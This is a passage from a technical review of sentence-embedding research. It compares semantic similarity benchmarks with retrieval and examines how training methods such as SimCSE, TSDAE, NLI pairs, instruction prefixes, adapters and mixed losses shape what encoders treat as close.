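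Other researchers have distinguished similarity from relatedness. *Interpretable Semantic Textual Similarity* (2016) labels how parts of two sentences correspond, with separate labels for similar and related parts. Wang and colleagues give opposites as a case where the difference matters. A word's opposite should rank well below a more general term for it by similarity, but the two should rank about equally by relatedness.

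The lower levels are also hard to tell apart. One STS pair matches a report of 4,156 West Nile cases across the United States with a report of 293 cases in Indiana. These sentences could be judged to share only a topic or to share some details as well, and their average rating is 1.7. The boundary between 3 and 4 depends on whether a difference is important, but the scale does not specify to whom.

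To avoid such boundaries, Abdalla and colleagues built STR, the relatedness dataset that Wang and colleagues later used in EvalRank. Annotators saw four sentence pairs at a time and chose the most and the least related. A pair's score is the share of times annotators chose it as most related minus the share they chose it as least related, rescaled from 0 to 1. When the researchers repeatedly split the annotations in half and compared the resulting rankings, the average correlation was 0.84. People therefore agree quite well about relatedness even without a detailed definition.

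The relatedness dataset STR includes 250 sentence pairs from the similarity dataset STS, 50 from each one-point band of the similarity scale. Within four of these bands, Abdalla and colleagues report correlations of only 0.19 to 0.49 between the similarity and relatedness rankings. They conclude that the two kinds of judgement differ considerably in how they rank pairs within a band. But correlations are lower within such narrow bands because the similarity scores vary less, and with 50 pairs the 95% confidence interval for the lowest correlation runs from about -0.10 to 0.45. The two rankings could still agree well over the full scale.

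### Similar in what respect?

A deeper criticism is that STS doesn't define in what respect two sentences should be alike. Wang and colleagues give an example from a word similarity test, where raters gave "stock" and "oil" 6.34 out of 10 but "stock" and "egg" 1.81. The raters were evidently thinking of the stock market, not a supermarket's stock.

Deshpande, Jimenez and colleagues (2023), in *C-STS*, express the problem as a formula. If *c₁*, *c₂* and so on are separate respects in which two sentences can be compared, a rater's overall score is

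$$\mathrm{sim}(s_1,s_2)=\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{sim}_{c_i}(s_1,s_2),\qquad \sum_i w_i=1$$

Each rater chooses the weights *w* without stating them. One of the pairs describes a windsurfer skimming the water and a surfer riding a wave. The two are alike in the board they stand on (5 on a scale from 1 to 5) but not in what propels them (1). A rater who gives the board a weight of 0.8 gets 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2, while one who gives it 0.3 gets 2.2. Both raters score the board and the propulsion identically, and averaging their overall ratings hides that they disagree only about the weights.

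Conditional STS is an alternative that rates how similar two sentences are in a stated respect. Annotators wrote two conditions for each pair of image captions, one that makes the captions similar and one that makes them different. Other annotators then rated the pair under each condition. The dataset has 18,908 items.

Encoders with excellent STS scores failed almost completely on conditional STS. SimCSE-large scored 88.1 on STS-B but only 1.9 there, even though its input included the condition. The score is so low partly because each sentence pair appears twice, once with a condition that makes the similarity high and once with a condition that makes it low. An encoder that ignores the condition gives both items the same cosine. The result therefore shows that SimCSE did not use the condition, which its training had never required it to do. After training on conditional STS, it reached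 47.5.

Newer encoders, which accept written instructions, do better. In *CASE*, Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025) tested NV-Embed-v2, an encoder built on a large language model, on a corrected version of the data. It scored 22.1 when it embedded each sentence with the condition in the instruction, and 33.9 when it embedded the condition with the sentence in the instruction. Subtracting the embedding of the condition alone, which removes what both sides have in common, raised the score to 37.6. SimCSE scored less than 9 on the same data in every arrangement.

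Zhang and colleagues regard ranking documents for a query as a task of the same kind, with the query as the condition. The comparison is useful because a query tells the system which aspects of similarity matter, and STS leaves that out. But their best method is awkward for searching a large collection. Each embedding depends on both the sentence and the condition, so a developer would have to embed every document again for each new condition.

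Specifying the respect in which two sentences are compared still leaves some ambiguity. Tu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistically Conditioned Semantic Textual Similarity*, rated 2,834 of the items again and disagreed with the original rating on 55%. Some conditions did not suit a five-point scale. If the condition is the number of people, for example, it is unclear whether two people and three people are nearly alike or simply different. Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025), in *Annotating Training Data for Conditional Semantic Textual Similarity Measurement*, used language models to rewrite the conditions and revise the training ratings, which raised one model's score from 69.7 to 73.9 on the same test items.

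### Should embeddings capture what a text implies?

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue more broadly that embedding research focuses too much on surface meaning. "Sam quit smoking" implies that Sam used to smoke, and "Bart managed to pass the test" implies that nobody expected it. A text can also convey its writer's attitude or social background without stating it. They argue that the usual training data, including STS, teaches encoders little about such implied meaning, and that the usual benchmarks seldom test for it.

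A pilot study compared 14 embedding models with a simple method based on the words a text contains. Its seven datasets covered implied meaning, attitudes towards politicians, hate speech, social bias and political leaning. Random guessing averaged 44.8% accuracy and the simple method 62.2%. The smaller encoders scored 64.8% to 69.8%, and the models built on large language models scored 73.5% to 75.2%.

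The best model's 13-point gain over word matching is substantial, although Sun and colleagues describe the gains as marginal, which is fair for the smaller encoders. The tests involved assigning labels to texts, not finding texts for a query, so they do not show how much implied meaning matters in search. OpenAI's embeddings did relatively well in the pilot despite ranking lower on MTEB, which suggests at least that standard benchmarks miss part of this ability.

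Sun and colleagues also respond to the view that surface meaning may be enough for search because language models can deal with the rest afterwards. They argue that an encoder often chooses which texts the language model will see, so if it discards the signs of a writer's attitude, the model may never receive the texts it needs. This is a good argument for searches in which attitude matters, but those searches differ in which attitude the results should have. Someone looking for support wants arguments on the same side, while ArguAna rewards retrieving arguments on the opposite side. Even an encoder that captures attitude therefore needs some indication of which side the searcher wants.

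### Where sameness of meaning is the aim

None of these criticisms makes STS a bad test of what it was designed to measure. In *MUSTS*, Ranasinghe, Hettiarachchi and colleagues (2025) treat judging how far two sentences convey the same meaning as a task in its own right. Their benchmark covers 13 languages and includes only datasets that follow the STS rating guidelines. They exclude datasets annotated for relatedness, including the Polish and Finnish ones in MTEB, although they accept that such data may suit a general embedding benchmark. However, they follow the 2013 guidelines, whose lowest rating levels still include relatedness.

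Someone merging duplicate records or checking whether a paraphrase has kept the original meaning needs to know whether two texts mean the same thing. MTEB's pair classification category tests something close to this, using one set of duplicate customer questions and two sets of paraphrased tweets. Across all 31 models in the 2022 table, STS scores have a rank correlation of 0.67 with pair classification scores and 0.41 with retrieval scores.

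Even here, the model with the better STS average can perform worse. SGPT-5.8B-nli has a higher STS average than its search-trained counterpart but scores lower on all three datasets, with 80.5 against 93.8 on the customer questions. One pair in that set matches the phrase "Franklin U722 USB modem signal strength" with a full question about how to tell whether a Franklin U772 modem has a weak signal. The annotators marked the two as duplicates, although the model numbers differ and only one is phrased as a question. Both customers need the same answer, which is closer to relevance than to the sameness of meaning that STS raters judge.

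## What does each training method teach an encoder to treat as close?

GTR and Sentence-T5 (ST5) start from the same pretrained model, yet GTR is much better at search and ST5 scores higher on STS. They differ mainly in the text pairs they were trained on. Every training method builds in an assumption, called its inductive bias, about which texts belong close together. This bias comes from which texts the method pulls together and which it pushes apart, and it determines which differences the encoder can ignore.

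### The same sentence twice

The basic version of SimCSE needs no labelled pairs. Gao, Yao and Chen (2021), in *SimCSE*, pair each sentence with itself. They pass it through the encoder twice with dropout, a standard technique that switches off a random tenth of certain values inside the network. Each pass switches off different values, so the two embeddings differ slightly. For sentence *i* in a batch of *N* sentences, the contrastive loss introduced earlier becomes

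$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(h_i,h_i')/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\mathrm{sim}(h_i,h_j')/\tau}}$$

where *h* and *h′* are a sentence's two embeddings, sim is cosine similarity and τ is a constant. Training pulls the two embeddings of each sentence together and pushes them away from the other sentences in the batch, of which there are usually 63.

With BERT, this method scores 82.5 on the STS-B development pairs. The score falls to 71.1 without dropout, and to 43.6 if dropout switches off the same values in both passes. Either change makes the two embeddings identical, so the encoder learns nothing from pulling them together.

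The two copies of a sentence have the same words, order and length, so the encoder learns to ignore little besides the dropout noise and can use any of these shared features to recognise a match. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *ESimCSE*, suspected that SimCSE relies partly on length, because the other sentences in the batch usually have different lengths. Across seven STS test sets, SimCSE's scores were 18.18 points away from the rescaled human ratings for pairs whose lengths differed by at most three, and 16.34 points away for the rest. The gap is small, and the two groups may differ in other ways. But varying the length did help. Repeating a few random words in one copy of each sentence, as in "I like like this apple", raised the STS-B development score from 82.45 to 84.09.

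A preference for equal lengths should do little harm on STS, which compares single sentences, but more harm in search, where a three-word query may have to match a long passage. Wu, Gao and colleagues measured the effect on STS but not on search, so the claim about search is conjecture.

### Alignment and uniformity

Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed two measures in 2020 that help explain what contrastive training does. Alignment is the average squared distance between the embeddings of paired texts. Uniformity measures how evenly the embeddings of all texts spread through the space. With embeddings *f(x)* scaled to length 1, they are

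$$\ell_{\text{align}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,x^+)}\,\|f(x)-f(x^+)\|^2,\qquad \ell_{\text{uniform}}=\log\,\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,e^{-2\|f(x)-f(y)\|^2}$$

where 𝔼 means an average, over matching pairs in the first formula and over random pairs in the second. Lower is better for both. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine, so pairs with a cosine of 0.9 have an alignment of 0.2. Uniformity is 0 if every text has the same embedding and -4 if every two embeddings are at right angles.

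The contrastive loss improves both. Gao and colleagues show that, as the number of other sentences grows, it approaches the sum of two terms:

$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\cos(x,x^+)\big]+\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{x^-}\,e^{\cos(x,x^-)/\tau}\Big]$$

The first term rewards high cosines for matching pairs, and the second penalises high cosines for everything else. In experiments, SimCSE mostly improved uniformity and left alignment about as good as in BERT. Which sentences SimCSE places close together therefore seems to depend mostly on BERT, while SimCSE's own training mainly spreads the embeddings out. Whitening also spreads out BERT's embeddings and raises its STS scores, without any training.

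Alignment depends on which pairs count as matching. Suppose an encoder gives "How long should I boil an egg?" a cosine of 0.9 with a paraphrase and 0.4 with a passage that answers it. Its alignment is 0.2 for the paraphrase pair and 1.2 for the answer pair. Gao and colleagues measured alignment on STS-B pairs rated above 4, so a good value in their experiments means near-paraphrases are close together. It doesn't measure how close questions are to their answers.

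### Rebuilding a damaged sentence

TSDAE has no pairs at all. Wang, Reimers and Gurevych delete 60% of the words in a sentence at random, encode what remains as a single vector, and train a second network, the decoder, to write out the original sentence from that vector. Training maximises

$$J=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{l}\log P(x_t\mid \tilde{x})\Big]$$

where *x̃* is the damaged sentence and *xₜ* is the *t*-th of the *l* tokens in the original.

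In an ordinary transformer, the decoder can look back at the vector of every input token. TSDAE's decoder can look only at the sentence embedding *s*. If *H* holds the decoder's own vectors, one per row, and *d* is the length of *s*, this step is

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{H s}{\sqrt{d}}\right)s^{\top}=\mathbf{1}\,s^{\top}$$

Softmax turns each row of scores into weights that add up to 1. The decoder attends to only one vector, so that vector's weight is always 1, and every position in the decoder receives the same *s*. Any information the decoder needs about the input has to fit into that vector.

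TSDAE's decoder must reconstruct each sentence from its embedding, so different sentences need different embeddings, even though the training does not push them apart directly. The encoder learns to ignore which words happen to be missing, and training favours embeddings that keep whatever helps to reconstruct the sentence, including names, technical terms and word order. Masked language modelling also removes words, but it trains the vectors of individual tokens to predict them. It never trains the average of those vectors, so any good sentence embeddings are a by-product.

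Wang, Reimers and Gurevych suggest that removing words makes embeddings more robust, and that this is why TSDAE and masked language modelling did better than SimCSE on average over their four task datasets. This is plausible but untested, because the methods also differ in many other ways. When Gao and colleagues added word deletion to SimCSE, deleting a single word from one copy of each sentence lowered the STS-B development score from 82.5 to 75.9. If the same change improved SimCSE's results on the forum and science datasets, that would be good evidence for the explanation.

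A test by Wang, Reimers and Gurevych suggests that the methods differ less than their training objectives do. For each pair of relevant texts, they looked for the word whose removal most lowered the pair's cosine similarity. It was usually a noun, and they saw no significant differences between TSDAE, SimCSE, the other methods that train without labels and encoders trained on labelled pairs.

### Sentences that follow from one another

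To build a natural language inference (NLI) dataset, an annotator reads a sentence, called the premise, and writes three others. One must be true if the premise is true (entailment), one might be true (neutral) and one must be false (contradiction). For the premise "A man is playing the guitar on stage", the three might be "A man is performing", "The man is famous" and "The man is asleep at home".

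The supervised version of SimCSE pulls each premise towards its entailment and uses the contradiction as a hard negative, a text that looks like a match but isn't. If *h⁺* and *h⁻* are the embeddings of the entailments and contradictions, the loss becomes

$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(h_i,h_i^+)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(e^{\mathrm{sim}(h_i,h_j^+)/\tau}+e^{\mathrm{sim}(h_i,h_j^-)/\tau}\right)}$$

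The encoder learns to ignore changes in wording and some loss of detail, since a sentence that follows from another is often less detailed. It also learns to place contradictory sentences far apart, even if they describe the same scene.

Gao and colleagues trained BERT with the same contrastive loss on many kinds of pairs, which shows how much the pairs matter for STS.

| Texts pulled together | STS-B development score |
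|---|---|
| A sentence and the next one in the text | 67.1 |
| A sentence and itself, with one word deleted | 75.9 |
| A premise and a contradiction | 77.6 |
| Two captions of the same image | 81.4 |
| Two matching Quora questions | 81.8 |
| A sentence and itself, with dropout only | 82.5 |
| A premise and a neutral sentence | 82.9 |
| A premise and an entailment | 84.9 |
| The same, with contradictions as hard negatives | 86.2 |

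Entailments worked best. Gao and colleagues note that entailments share fewer words with their premises (39% overlap) than matching Quora questions share with each other (60%). An encoder trained on entailments therefore has to rely less on shared words. Surprisingly, an encoder trained to put contradictory sentences close together still scores 77.6, probably because a premise and its contradiction usually share a topic, and few STS-B pairs require telling contradiction from agreement.

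NLI training favours STS, but it can also help with search when the query and target are alike. When Wang, Reimers and Gurevych trained BERT by masked language modelling on forum text and then on NLI and STS pairs, its AskUbuntu score rose from 54.3 to 60.6 and its CQADupStack score from 11.7 to 14.3. Adding STS pairs to NLI training helps much less on the task datasets. In the same paper, it raised a Sentence-BERT model's STS-B score from 83.9 to 87.3, but its average over the four task datasets only from 52.0 to 52.3.

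### Questions and the passages that answer them

Training a search encoder pulls a query toward a relevant passage and pushes it away from the passages that belong to other queries in the batch. It can use the same loss as supervised SimCSE, with the relevant passage in place of the entailment and a hard negative, a similar passage that doesn't answer the query, in place of the contradiction. For the question about boiling eggs, a good hard negative would be a passage about boiling pasta, or one that discusses eggs but doesn't give a boiling time. The encoder learns to treat a query and a passage that answers it as close, even if they differ in length and form and the passage contains extra facts.

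Hard negatives have a large influence because the loss pushes each negative away in proportion to its term in the denominator. Suppose τ is 0.05 and the right passage has a cosine of 0.8. Relative to that passage, a near miss with a cosine of 0.75 has a weight of *e*⁻¹, or 0.37, and an unrelated passage with a cosine of 0.1 has a weight of *e*⁻¹⁴, or less than one in a million. One near miss therefore counts as much as about 440,000 unrelated passages, so the choice of hard negatives largely determines which fine distinctions the encoder learns. Contradictions teach it to separate a sentence from its denial, while near-miss passages teach it to separate text that answers a question from text that is only on the right topic.

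The best training pairs for a search task are the ones that the task itself counts as relevant. When Wang, Reimers and Gurevych trained BERT on such pairs for each of their datasets, it scored higher than TSDAE on AskUbuntu (63.8 against 59.4), CQADupStack (16.3 against 14.5) and SciDocs (87.9 against 74.0). The gain was largest on SciDocs, where relevant papers may have little in common except that one cites the other. However, SciDocs also had the most labelled data, with 380,000 examples to AskUbuntu's 23,000.

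### One base model, two kinds of pairs

GTR and ST5 both use the encoder half of Google's T5 language model. According to Muennighoff and colleagues, they differ only in the datasets used to train them further. ST5 finished with NLI pairs, and GTR with MS MARCO queries and passages. The averages in MTEB's 2022 table show a consistent trade-off between semantic similarity and retrieval scores.

| Size | STS: ST5 | STS: GTR | Retrieval: ST5 | Retrieval: GTR | Reranking: ST5 | Reranking: GTR |
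|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 81.14 | 77.07 | 33.63 | 44.67 | 53.09 | 54.23 |
| Large | 81.83 | 78.19 | 36.71 | 47.42 | 54.00 | 55.36 |
| XL | 81.66 | 77.80 | 38.47 | 47.96 | 54.71 | 55.96 |
| XXL | 82.63 | 78.38 | 42.24 | 48.48 | 56.43 | 56.65 |

ST5 leads by about 4 points on STS at every size. GTR leads by 6 to 11 points on retrieval, but by at most 1.4 on reranking. The smallest GTR model, whose T5 encoder has 110 million parameters, retrieves better than the largest ST5 model, which has 4.8 billion. Leaving out MS MARCO, which GTR was trained on, reduces the largest GTR model's retrieval lead only from 6.2 to about 5.5 points.

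Ni, Hernández Ábrego and colleagues (2021), in *Sentence-T5*, trained ST5 first on 2 billion question-answer pairs from community websites and then on 275,000 NLI examples, about one for every 7,300 pairs. The first stage did not hurt STS, since the base model averaged 83.34 on seven STS datasets with both stages and 81.92 with NLI alone. So the NLI data, which came last and included hard negatives, seems to have mattered far more than its small share of the training data would suggest.

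The two SGPT versions, one trained on NLI and the other on MS MARCO, show a similar trade-off, but the range of subjects in their training data may also matter. The MS MARCO version is better at clustering, or grouping texts by subject (40.35 against 36.98 for the largest model). Clustering involves no queries, so practice at matching queries with passages is unlikely to explain the difference. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that encoders trained only on NLI perform poorly on unfamiliar topics, and that MS MARCO helps because it is much larger.

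This explanation fits ST5 less well, since its 2 billion question-answer pairs must have covered many topics. ST5 is slightly better than GTR at clustering at every model size, but much worse at retrieval. The comparison between ST5 and GTR is therefore the better evidence of the two that the type of pair matters in its own right.

### What happens when one word changes?

STS gives each encoder a single score, which can hide large differences in what encoders treat as similar. The HEROS dataset tests for these differences. To build it, Chiang, Chuang and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS*, took 1,000 sentences from Reddit comments and made six altered copies of each. In four copies, they replaced a verb or adjective with a synonym, an opposite, a misspelling or a random word that BERT suggested. For example, they replaced "illegal" with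 "illegitimate", "legal", "illiegal" and "here". In the other two, they negated either the main verb or the word they had replaced in the first four.

They then measured the average cosine between originals and copies for 60 encoders, adjusted for how high each encoder's cosines are for random pairs. HEROS has no right answers, because whether a sentence should lie close to its negation depends on the use. These are some of the results:

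| Encoder | Training pairs | Synonym | Opposite | Main verb negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe average | None | 0.861 | 0.831 | 0.988 |
| SimCSE (BERT-base) | Same sentence twice | 0.906 | 0.828 | 0.915 |
| SimCSE (BERT-base) | NLI | 0.940 | 0.783 | 0.778 |
| GTR-XXL | Questions and answers | 0.903 | 0.812 | 0.910 |
| ST5-XXL | Questions and answers, then NLI | 0.939 | 0.654 | 0.662 |
| RoBERTa-large | 32 mixed datasets | 0.928 | 0.834 | 0.884 |
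| DistilRoBERTa | Paraphrases, including NLI | 0.926 | 0.742 | 0.734 |

The encoders trained without labels are largely insensitive to negation. The basic SimCSE puts a sentence slightly closer to its negation than to a copy with one word replaced by a synonym. This is expected, because its training includes no pairs of sentences with nearly the same words and opposite meanings. NLI training lowers the similarity between a sentence and its negation from 0.915 to 0.778. GTR and ST5 differ in the same way. SNCSE, which is also trained without labelled pairs, is a partial exception. Its developers generated negated sentences for training, but only some versions became more sensitive to negation.

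The last two encoders in the table have nearly identical average STS scores, 81.07 and 81.12, but only DistilRoBERTa clearly separates a sentence from its negation. Chiang and colleagues point out that NLI makes up only 0.24% of the training data for the encoders trained on everything. STS scores don't reflect the difference partly because STS datasets seldom pair a sentence with its negation. Sentence pairs in STS-B share far fewer words than those in HEROS, with an average overlap score of 55.8 compared with 92.9.

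Insensitivity to negation may even help with search. Someone who asks whether raw eggs are safe needs a passage that answers the question, whether the answer is yes or no. Chiang and colleagues give a similar explanation for the question-answer encoders' results, that a negated answer is usually still an answer. If so, the contradictions in NLI data could teach an encoder to place some texts that a searcher wants far from the query. HEROS shows that the encoders have different biases, but it includes no search task, so it doesn't show whether sensitivity to negation lowers search scores.

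### "Cats chase mice" and "Mice chase cats"

Encoders can also miss who does what to whom. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2023) found in *How Well Do Text Embedding Models Understand Syntax?* that SimCSE and a Sentence-BERT model both give "Cats chase mice" and "Mice chase cats" a high similarity. They then had ChatGPT rewrite sentences from six datasets and score how well each rewrite kept the original meaning. Some rewrites kept the meaning, such as those that changed active to passive, while others reversed the roles or altered the relations between things.

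All 12 encoders did poorly. On the pairs with changed relations, their average Spearman scores ranged from 19.85 for a small Sentence-BERT model to 41.55 for ST5-XL. Scores on the grammatical rewrites were mostly lower, from 13.15 to 23.37, but they are harder to interpret. If nearly every rewrite keeps the meaning, the correct ratings are almost all high, and that narrow range alone would produce a low correlation.

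Zhang, Feng and colleagues retrained Sentence-BERT on STS-B pairs after swapping the relations in the second sentence of each pair and keeping the original human ratings. A pair could keep its high rating even though the cats and the mice had switched roles in one sentence. The retrained model scored 85.2 on the normal STS-B test, compared with 86.2 after normal training. An encoder can evidently score well on STS without learning from its training pairs that word order matters.

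Encoders can learn to recognize changed relations from added training examples. After Zhang, Feng and colleagues added 10,000 similar ChatGPT rewrites of each type to the training data, the score on changed relations rose from 24.9 to 60.1, while the STS-B score fell from 86.7 to 84.4. Some of the gain may come from familiarity with ChatGPT's style, since ChatGPT wrote both the added training examples and the test examples.

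Word order probably doesn't explain why STS and search scores diverge, because most searches don't seem to depend on it much either. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) found that scrambling the input words made models worse at nearly all the language understanding tasks it tested, but that the loss was small or absent if a language model first guessed the original order. Readers can usually tell from the words alone how they fit together, since cats chase mice far more often than the reverse. BM25 keyword search, which ignores word order, scored 13.3 on CQADupStack in the TSDAE paper, ahead of SimCSE's 12.4.

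### Is the test or the training to blame?

Researchers who agree that STS is a poor guide to search give different reasons. In the TSDAE paper, Wang, Reimers and Gurevych mainly blamed the test's data and measure. In *Sentence Representation Learning with Generative Objective rather than Contrastive Objective*, Wu and Zhao (2022) instead blame inductive bias. They cite the TSDAE paper for the view that good STS scores need not carry over to retrieval and reranking because of an "obvious inductive bias", but they don't say what the bias is. An earlier version of their paper, *Generative or Contrastive?*, makes the same claim without a citation. The closest the TSDAE paper comes to this claim is its suggestion about removing words.

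Wu and Zhao's alternative, PaSeR, trains an encoder to preserve the important phrases in a sentence. A keyword program picks out a phrase, and the encoder embeds the sentence once in full and once with the phrase hidden. A decoder has to rebuild the phrase from the two embeddings. PaSeR combines this with masked language modelling, and its supervised version also uses SimCSE's contrastive loss on NLI pairs. Wu and Zhao compared both versions with SimCSE on STS, on searching for duplicate Quora questions and on reranking AskUbuntu questions.

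| Method | STS average | Quora MAP | Quora MRR | AskUbuntu MAP | AskUbuntu MRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCSE, no labels | 76.25 | 75.42 | 62.69 | 50.63 | 63.49 |
| PaSeR, no labels | 76.16 | 76.30 | 65.07 | 50.51 | 64.56 |
| SimCSE, with NLI | 81.57 | 76.17 | 63.94 | 51.50 | 66.16 |
| PaSeR, with NLI | 82.61 | 76.22 | 65.13 | 52.28 | 67.31 |

Without labels, the two methods score about the same on STS, and PaSeR scores higher on Quora, especially by MRR. On AskUbuntu, each method scores slightly higher on one measure. The AskUbuntu test set in the TSDAE paper had only 200 queries, and if Wu and Zhao used the same one, differences of about a point could easily be due to chance.

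The comparison also can't show that the training objective caused the gains. When trained without labels, PaSeR learned from sentences in the STS datasets, whereas SimCSE learned from Wikipedia. PaSeR also relied on replacing words with synonyms, and its STS-B score falls from 79.3 to 74.5 without this step. Both search tasks match questions with questions, so neither tests whether contrastive training hurts performance when queries and passages differ.

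Masked language modelling seems to conflict with SimCSE's contrastive objective. Wu and Zhao report that adding it to SimCSE lowers the STS average from 76.25 to 58.57. But Ni and colleagues note that a RoBERTa version of SimCSE had its best classification results with the same addition.

The two explanations are compatible, and each has better evidence than the PaSeR results. ST5 and GTR share a base model and are evaluated on the same tests, but they rank in opposite orders on STS and retrieval, so their training must be part of the reason. The measure matters too, because EvalRank scores the same STS pairs as a search, and this changes how encoders rank without any retraining.

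## Can one encoder do well at both?

Unlike ST5 and GTR, many newer encoders are trained on a mix of STS and search data, and some do well on both tests. Of the 26 encoders that El Assadi and colleagues compared, Octen-8B had the highest retrieval average (56.0) and an STS average of 88.7, 0.1 below the best.

The conflict has not disappeared, however. *jina-embeddings-v5-text* (Akram, Sturua and colleagues, 2026) lists English MTEB scores for several small encoders. Snowflake's model and Jina's older v3 model are almost the same size (568 and 572 million parameters), but Snowflake's scores higher on retrieval (58.6 to 54.3) and Jina's scores higher on STS (85.8 to 78.1). Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, which is only slightly larger, beats both on both tests, with 61.8 on retrieval and 86.6 on STS.

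### When one vector is not enough

Similarity and search sometimes require opposite rankings of the same texts. For the question "How long should I boil an egg?", the remark "Many people wonder how long to boil an egg" gets a higher STS score than a passage that gives the boiling times, but a search should rank the passage higher. An encoder that gives each text only one vector can't produce both rankings.

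Suppose that the remark has the vector (1, 0) and the passage has (0.6, 0.8). Here are two possible vectors for the question:

| Vector for the question | Cosine with the remark | Cosine with the passage |
|---|---|---|
| (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| (0.80, 0.60) | 0.80 | 0.96 |

An encoder can serve both uses if it gives the question the first vector for STS and the second for search, even if the other two vectors stay the same.

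Benchmarks probably contain few such cases. STS datasets seldom pair a question with a passage that answers it, and most search collections contain few texts that merely repeat the query. An encoder that produces one vector per text might therefore score well on both kinds of benchmark.

### Prefixes and instructions

The simplest way to get different vectors is to mark each text's role, as SGPT does. Jina's v5 models add "Query:" to search queries and "Document:" to passages. For STS, they add "Document:" to both sentences.

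With the prefix, the model receives "Query: How long should I boil an egg?" As the token vectors pass through the layers, they take in information from both the prefix and the question. The embedding is the final vector of a marker at the end of the text, so it also depends on the prefix. Training gives the prefix its effect by moving the embeddings of texts that start with "Query:" closer to those of the passages that answer them.

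Qwen3-Embedding accepts longer instructions that describe the task. Akram and colleagues tested its 0.6B model with one general instruction per task category and with a specific instruction for each dataset.

| Test | General instruction | Specific instructions |
|---|---|---|
| English retrieval | 59.8 | 61.8 |
| English reranking | 46.2 | 48.2 |
| Multilingual retrieval | 64.2 | 64.7 |
| Multilingual reranking | 62.2 | 61.4 |
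| English STS | 86.6 | 86.6 |

Specific instructions raised the score on ArguAna, the counter-argument task, from 67.5 to 71.0, and on AskUbuntu from 60.9 to 65.1. But they lowered the score from 95.3 to 84.8 on a test of finding a passkey hidden in a long text. Qwen3 has no dataset-specific instructions for STS, so the STS scores are identical and the comparison doesn't show how instructions affect STS.

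### Separate adapters

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains while leaving the main model unchanged. Jina's models use a type called LoRA. If *W* is one of the model's weight matrices and *h* is the vector entering it, the output changes from *Wh* to

$$Wh+\frac{\alpha}{r}BAh$$

Matrix *A* compresses *h* to *r* numbers, and *B* expands the result to the output size. In the v5 models, both *r* and the constant α are 32, so the fraction equals 1. For a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix, the adapter adds 65,536 weights to the original 1,048,576, or about 6%.

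When the egg question passes through the model, the adapter adds a correction to the question's token vectors at each adapted matrix, and later layers use the corrected vectors. The retrieval and text-matching adapters make different corrections, so they produce different embeddings of the question even with the same prefix. The v5 models also have adapters for clustering and classification, making four in total. Their predecessor, v3, had five, according to *TabEmbed* (2026).

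Akram and colleagues report scores for both v5 models before and after they added the adapters:

| Model and benchmark | Retrieval before | Retrieval after | STS before | STS after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, English | 58.5 | 60.1 | 82.3 | 88.1 |
| Nano, English | 58.3 | 58.8 | 83.6 | 88.3 |
| Small, multilingual | 63.5 | 64.9 | 74.3 | 78.9 |
| Nano, multilingual | 62.1 | 63.3 | 74.5 | 78.2 |

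The STS gains are larger, but part of them probably comes from training on data similar to the tests. The text-matching adapter was trained on SICK, the 2012 STS contest and similar datasets. With it, the small model's score rose from 78.2 to 91.6 on SICK-R and from 88.0 to 94.8 on STS-B, but fell from 87.3 to 85.2 on the biomedical set BIOSSES. It also fell from 64.6 to 60.9 on SemRel, whose annotators judged relatedness instead of similarity.

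The two adapters also had different training data and losses, so the gains don't show that separate weights are necessary. Akram and colleagues don't report the retrieval adapter's STS scores or the text-matching adapter's retrieval scores. Those scores would show how much the two uses conflict.

Adapters can also increase storage. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025) object in *CoDiEmb* that a document needs a separate embedding for each task it appears in.

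### A different loss for each kind of data

Zhang, Song and colleagues instead trained their model, CoDiEmb, with a single set of weights for both uses. Some training steps use search data and a contrastive loss, while others use rated sentence pairs and losses that reward ranking the pairs in the right order.

CoSENT, a simpler loss of this second kind, shows the difference. Jina's text-matching adapter uses a version of it. If *cᵢ* is the cosine of pair *i* and *yᵢ* is its human rating, the loss is

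$$\mathcal{L}=\ln\Big(1+\sum_{y_i>y_j}e^{(c_j-c_i)/\tau}\Big)$$

If a pair rated 5 has a cosine of 0.6, a pair rated 1 has a cosine of 0.7, and τ is 0.05, the CoSENT loss is ln(1 + *e*²) = 2.13. If the two cosines were swapped, the loss would be 0.13. CoSENT compares pairs even when they have no sentence in common, as Spearman correlation does and the usual contrastive loss does not.

CoDiEmb replaces CoSENT with a combination of losses, one of which is 1 minus the Pearson correlation. Another, unlike CoSENT, gives more weight to errors between pairs whose ratings are far apart.

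During a search step, training moves the egg question's embedding towards the passage's and away from the remark's. During an STS step, it adjusts the same weights so that the question and its paraphrase have a higher cosine than a lower-rated pair. After training, the model encodes the question in a single pass, with no adapter.

Zhang, Song and colleagues trained three existing models in several ways and tested them on eight Chinese retrieval datasets and seven Chinese STS datasets. Each cell gives the retrieval average, then the STS average.

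| Training | MiniCPM | Multilingual E5 | BGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search data only | 76.10 / 49.67 | 71.34 / 48.22 | 72.12 / 51.72 |
| STS data only | 62.28 / 68.83 | 48.02 / 66.37 | 45.64 / 66.26 |
| Both, contrastive loss for all | 74.23 / 60.53 | 70.90 / 56.32 | 71.73 / 58.09 |
| Both, CoSENT for all | 71.30 / 70.05 | 65.69 / 64.61 | 66.55 / 64.70 |
| Both, with tasks mixed in a step | 73.05 / 70.32 | 68.61 / 66.89 | 68.67 / 67.12 |
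| CoDiEmb | 75.73 / 71.15 | 70.39 / 67.94 | 71.14 / 67.78 |

CoDiEmb scores at most one point lower on retrieval than training on search data alone, and 16 to 21 points higher on STS. It also scores 1.5 to 2.3 points higher on STS than training on STS data alone, so the search data seems to help with STS too.

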